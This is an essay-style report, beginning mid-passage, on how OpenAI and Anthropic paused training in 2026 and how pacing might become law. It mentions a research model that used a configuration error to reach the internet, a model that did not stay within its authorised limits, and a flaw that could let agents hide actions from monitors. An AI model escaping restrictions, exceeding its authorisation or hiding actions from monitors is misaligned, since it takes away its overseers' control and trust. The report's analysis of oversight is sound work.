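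With this change, the argument from competition became company policy. But companies are most tempted to skimp on safety when a race is close, so the new condition removed the promise when it would have mattered most.

In a July letter to the US government, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier AI companies sought the means to slow the whole field but didn't ask anyone to stop. Amodei linked to the letter in September when he described the goal of his own plan.

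### Five halts in 2026

Between July and November OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed several kinds of work:

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities | One stage of training for models intended for release, and the largest planned run of that kind | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | OpenAI announced no outside check of the halt |
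| Anthropic, August | Incidents during its own cybersecurity tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Other training and existing products | Several weeks for the environments | Embedded evaluators started only later |
| OpenAI, September | A research model that gained internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days | METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's systems but had not verified the repairs |
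| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | A public release planned for October | Existing models | No new date reported | Anyone can see whether a model is on sale |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research and existing models | At least six weeks | Embedded evaluators, if they have enough access |

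A delayed release is much easier to check than a halt to training, because customers can see whether they can use a new model but not what a company is running in its own data centre.

### What OpenAI stopped after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first halt. After the attack, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

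On 7 August OpenAI also concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" danger level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its main safety rules. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

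OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and from each other, and to expand its monitoring. Under the new rules, detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computation as the work it monitors.

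The amount OpenAI pays for monitoring shows that the halt was more than a gesture. The halt also extended beyond the training runs. On 18 August, a significant amount of work on Astra was still paused until staff could move it to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first.

But OpenAI still released Astra soon after the halt. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. It began releasing the model on 3 September, with limits on its hacking abilities, less than four weeks after first concluding that the model might be Critical.

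Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its own standard, the Preparedness Framework, as its models approached the levels the framework describes. The changes OpenAI announced in August made its safeguards stricter, so the rewrite was probably an improvement. But a company that can rewrite its rules when a model approaches a limit could also loosen them.

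### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further by attacking it. OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model that had gained internet access.

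The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The 11 days are counted from the incident. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and the other work afterwards, so the pause in that other work may have been a little shorter.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired before it resumed training. One was in Brotli, a data compression program that many websites use. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attackers could have used this flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Even an 11-day pause was therefore useful to people outside the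 company.

OpenAI resumed training more than three weeks before it announced this on 23 October. A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have needed to know much sooner. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, described several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified this.

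Some outsiders do have legal power over OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company, notes that state attorneys general secured safety commitments when OpenAI restructured. The nonprofit that oversees the company kept full control over safety and security decisions. The group argues that these include how quickly to resume testing and training after an incident, and that the nonprofit is accountable for them. This may let the attorneys general question a pause that ended too soon, but it doesn't replace an inspector who can observe training as it happens.

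On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had already spent heavily on a finished product, so its decision was more like a drug company withholding an unsafe drug than a delay in starting work. But shelving a release doesn't stop a company from using what it learned to build the next model.

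### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic also had incidents, which Amodei described as similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. This was a sensible response to tests that had gone wrong, but Anthropic had a strong reason to act anyway, because a model that attacks other companies can expose its maker to lawsuits.

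The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is more interesting because he says no incident led to it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, mainly because it needed better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

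Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The two claims are compatible because a company can lose much of its lead without the world gaining much extra time.

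If frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic probably didn't have a commanding lead in November. It therefore seems to have held back when its February policy no longer told it to. Evidently, a promise to pause wasn't enough to bind the company in February, and the company didn't need one to hold back in November.

Anthropic also made other sacrifices, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that build more capable models. According to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, the company postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse. It also delayed the full internal use of an advanced model to allow more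 testing. Delaying internal use may matter more than delaying pretraining, because a model that helps researchers can speed up the rest of their work.

Smaller-scale research has continued, and Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for some of the lost time. He says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. But he hasn't said publicly what level of security or alignment would satisfy the company, so outsiders will have to take its word that it has met its standard.

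### From company promises to law

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

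Anthropic immediately committed to giving independent evaluators access, and Altman supported the idea too, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. The evaluators would examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, and would report incidents. Amodei considers such access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. For example, an evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm that pretraining had not secretly begun in November.

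The second step is harder because companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, since such an agreement may be a cartel. A company that says it would slow down if others did may therefore need a government's help, even if every rival is willing.

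The government's main response so far has been a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could help a company notice that it should stop, but they don't limit how fast anyone may train a model, and no court can enforce them.

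By November Amodei wanted legislation, and he proposed five principles for it:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before they train a new model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control.
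3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require the access that Anthropic now gives voluntarily.
4. **Speed limits on self-improvement.** A powerful new model would have to wait before it could help build its successor.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Developers would have to show better safety before they could move past certain levels of capability.

UA.News reports that, under the proposal, a regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous. None of the halts in 2026 required anyone other than the company to say no.

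OpenAI's statement of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, relies on laboratories agreeing on limits to superintelligence. Developers would also have to provide evidence of safeguards at each new threshold, and at the first they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

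OpenAI proposes measuring progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Before each word of a passage, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the *n* words that actually came probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gave half the words a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would forbid companies to go below a certain value.

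Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different models divide text differently. Suppose two models both give a whole passage a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 200, the first has a perplexity of 10 and the second about 3.2, although they predict the passage equally well. Companies could correct for this by calculating perplexity per character instead of per token, but they would also have to use the same test passages and make sure that no model had seen them in training.

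Diario TI reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could keep its system's perplexity above the limit and still make the system much more capable by letting it reason for longer. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, but they come from internal code that outsiders can't check. A common measure is useful for debate, but perplexity isn't yet ready for use in a binding agreement.

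### Who should set the pace?

Karpf objected to Amodei's plan five days after it appeared. He believes Amodei is sincere and thinks outside evaluation and cooperation with China are potentially good ideas. But he argues that the AI industry shouldn't regulate itself, that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, under threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the people around them, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He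 compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also cites the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

The evidence since then partly supports this. METR and Redwood found and published serious weaknesses at OpenAI, which is more than Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen would suggest. But the two groups could only report that they hadn't verified the repairs, and OpenAI had already resumed training. Such outsiders are useful critics, but they can't order a company to wait as a regulator could.

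Amodei's November proposal would bind Anthropic more tightly than its own policy does. Anthropic will keep a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days, while Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90. This answers another part of Karpf's criticism, that Amodei only favours rules that would make rivals adopt what Anthropic already does. But the law might still hurt smaller companies more, and Amodei would have helped to write it, so Karpf's warning about letting the industry design its own rules is still good. Karpf would rather see existing regulators act, and he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

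The companies' financial interests make their motives hard to judge. In September Karpf complained that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was reportedly telling investors that it could compete for markets worth more than $30 trillion. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News calls the largest share offering in history.

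Investors who paid for rapid growth would normally dislike a delay, so the announcement could have hurt the company. But a reputation for safety may also attract customers and employees, as Amodei says. He calls this a "race to the top" and relies on it to make rivals copy good practices. A safety measure is no less useful for being good for business, but companies won't necessarily adopt measures that only cost them money.

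Landymore mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if he didn't run OpenAI himself. OpenAI answers that restraint puts a company at a greater disadvantage when others don't share it. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI doesn't quantify this cost, but the complaint is plausible, and it is a reason to want common rules with an outside inspector, which OpenAI's own proposal doesn't provide.

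### Refusals outside the AI companies

Governments have occasionally forced AI companies to stop some activities. At the end of March 2023, days after the open letter appeared, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and new user controls. The order didn't affect training elsewhere. But a regulator imposed it, the company obeyed, and service resumed only after the company made changes, which can't all be said of the halts in 2026.

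Some places have temporarily blocked new data centres, which AI companies need to train and run their models. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land, and resumed in 2022 with stricter efficiency conditions. In August 2025 the city of St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a large project. Local bans don't stop frontier AI, since a company can build in the next county, but they could slow it if enough places with spare electricity did the same. Supporters of these bans are often more concerned about water, noise and power bills than about superintelligence, so a company that dealt with those problems might win them over.

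Professions have also set limits on using AI. After an almost five-month strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI to write. The same year NIH, the American medical research funder, barred the scientists who review grant applications from using generative AI for their critiques, mainly because it could expose confidential ideas. These limits were meant to protect particular kinds of work, not to stop anyone from building better models. But they show that people can decline a tool their competitors might use if a contract or rule covers everyone in the same position. A single screenwriter who refused would have had much less bargaining power.

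### How much do the pauses prove?

A supporter of stopping can cite OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that competition still leaves AI companies a choice. OpenAI halted its most advanced training twice in two months while its rivals carried on. It survived and resumed work with better security, though it permanently gave up one research model and shelved the release of another. Anthropic then delayed a model even though no accident had forced it to.

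A sceptic can answer that all of these halts were meant to help development continue. OpenAI stopped to train more safely, and Anthropic wants better security before it trains a more powerful model. The companies chose when to stop and set the conditions for starting again. Six weeks is also less than a quarter of the six months the signatories wanted in 2023, and Anthropic has stopped only one kind of training.

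The sceptic is right about what the companies intended, but the supporter's argument doesn't depend on their intentions. The halts refute the strict claim that a company in a race can't stop at all. They also show that companies can take some of the practical steps a longer pause would need, such as moving staff to other work and shutting down training while customers keep using their products. A country that ordered a six-month pause could require the same steps.

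They are much weaker evidence that a company would stay stopped once it began to fall behind. An 11-day halt uses up only about an eighth of a three-month lead, even if all progress stops, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to stay paused while a rival overtook it. Anthropic could face that harder decision in January. If its security still falls short by then and a competitor has released a better model, Anthropic will have to give up far more to keep Amodei's promise to extend the delay than it did when he made it.
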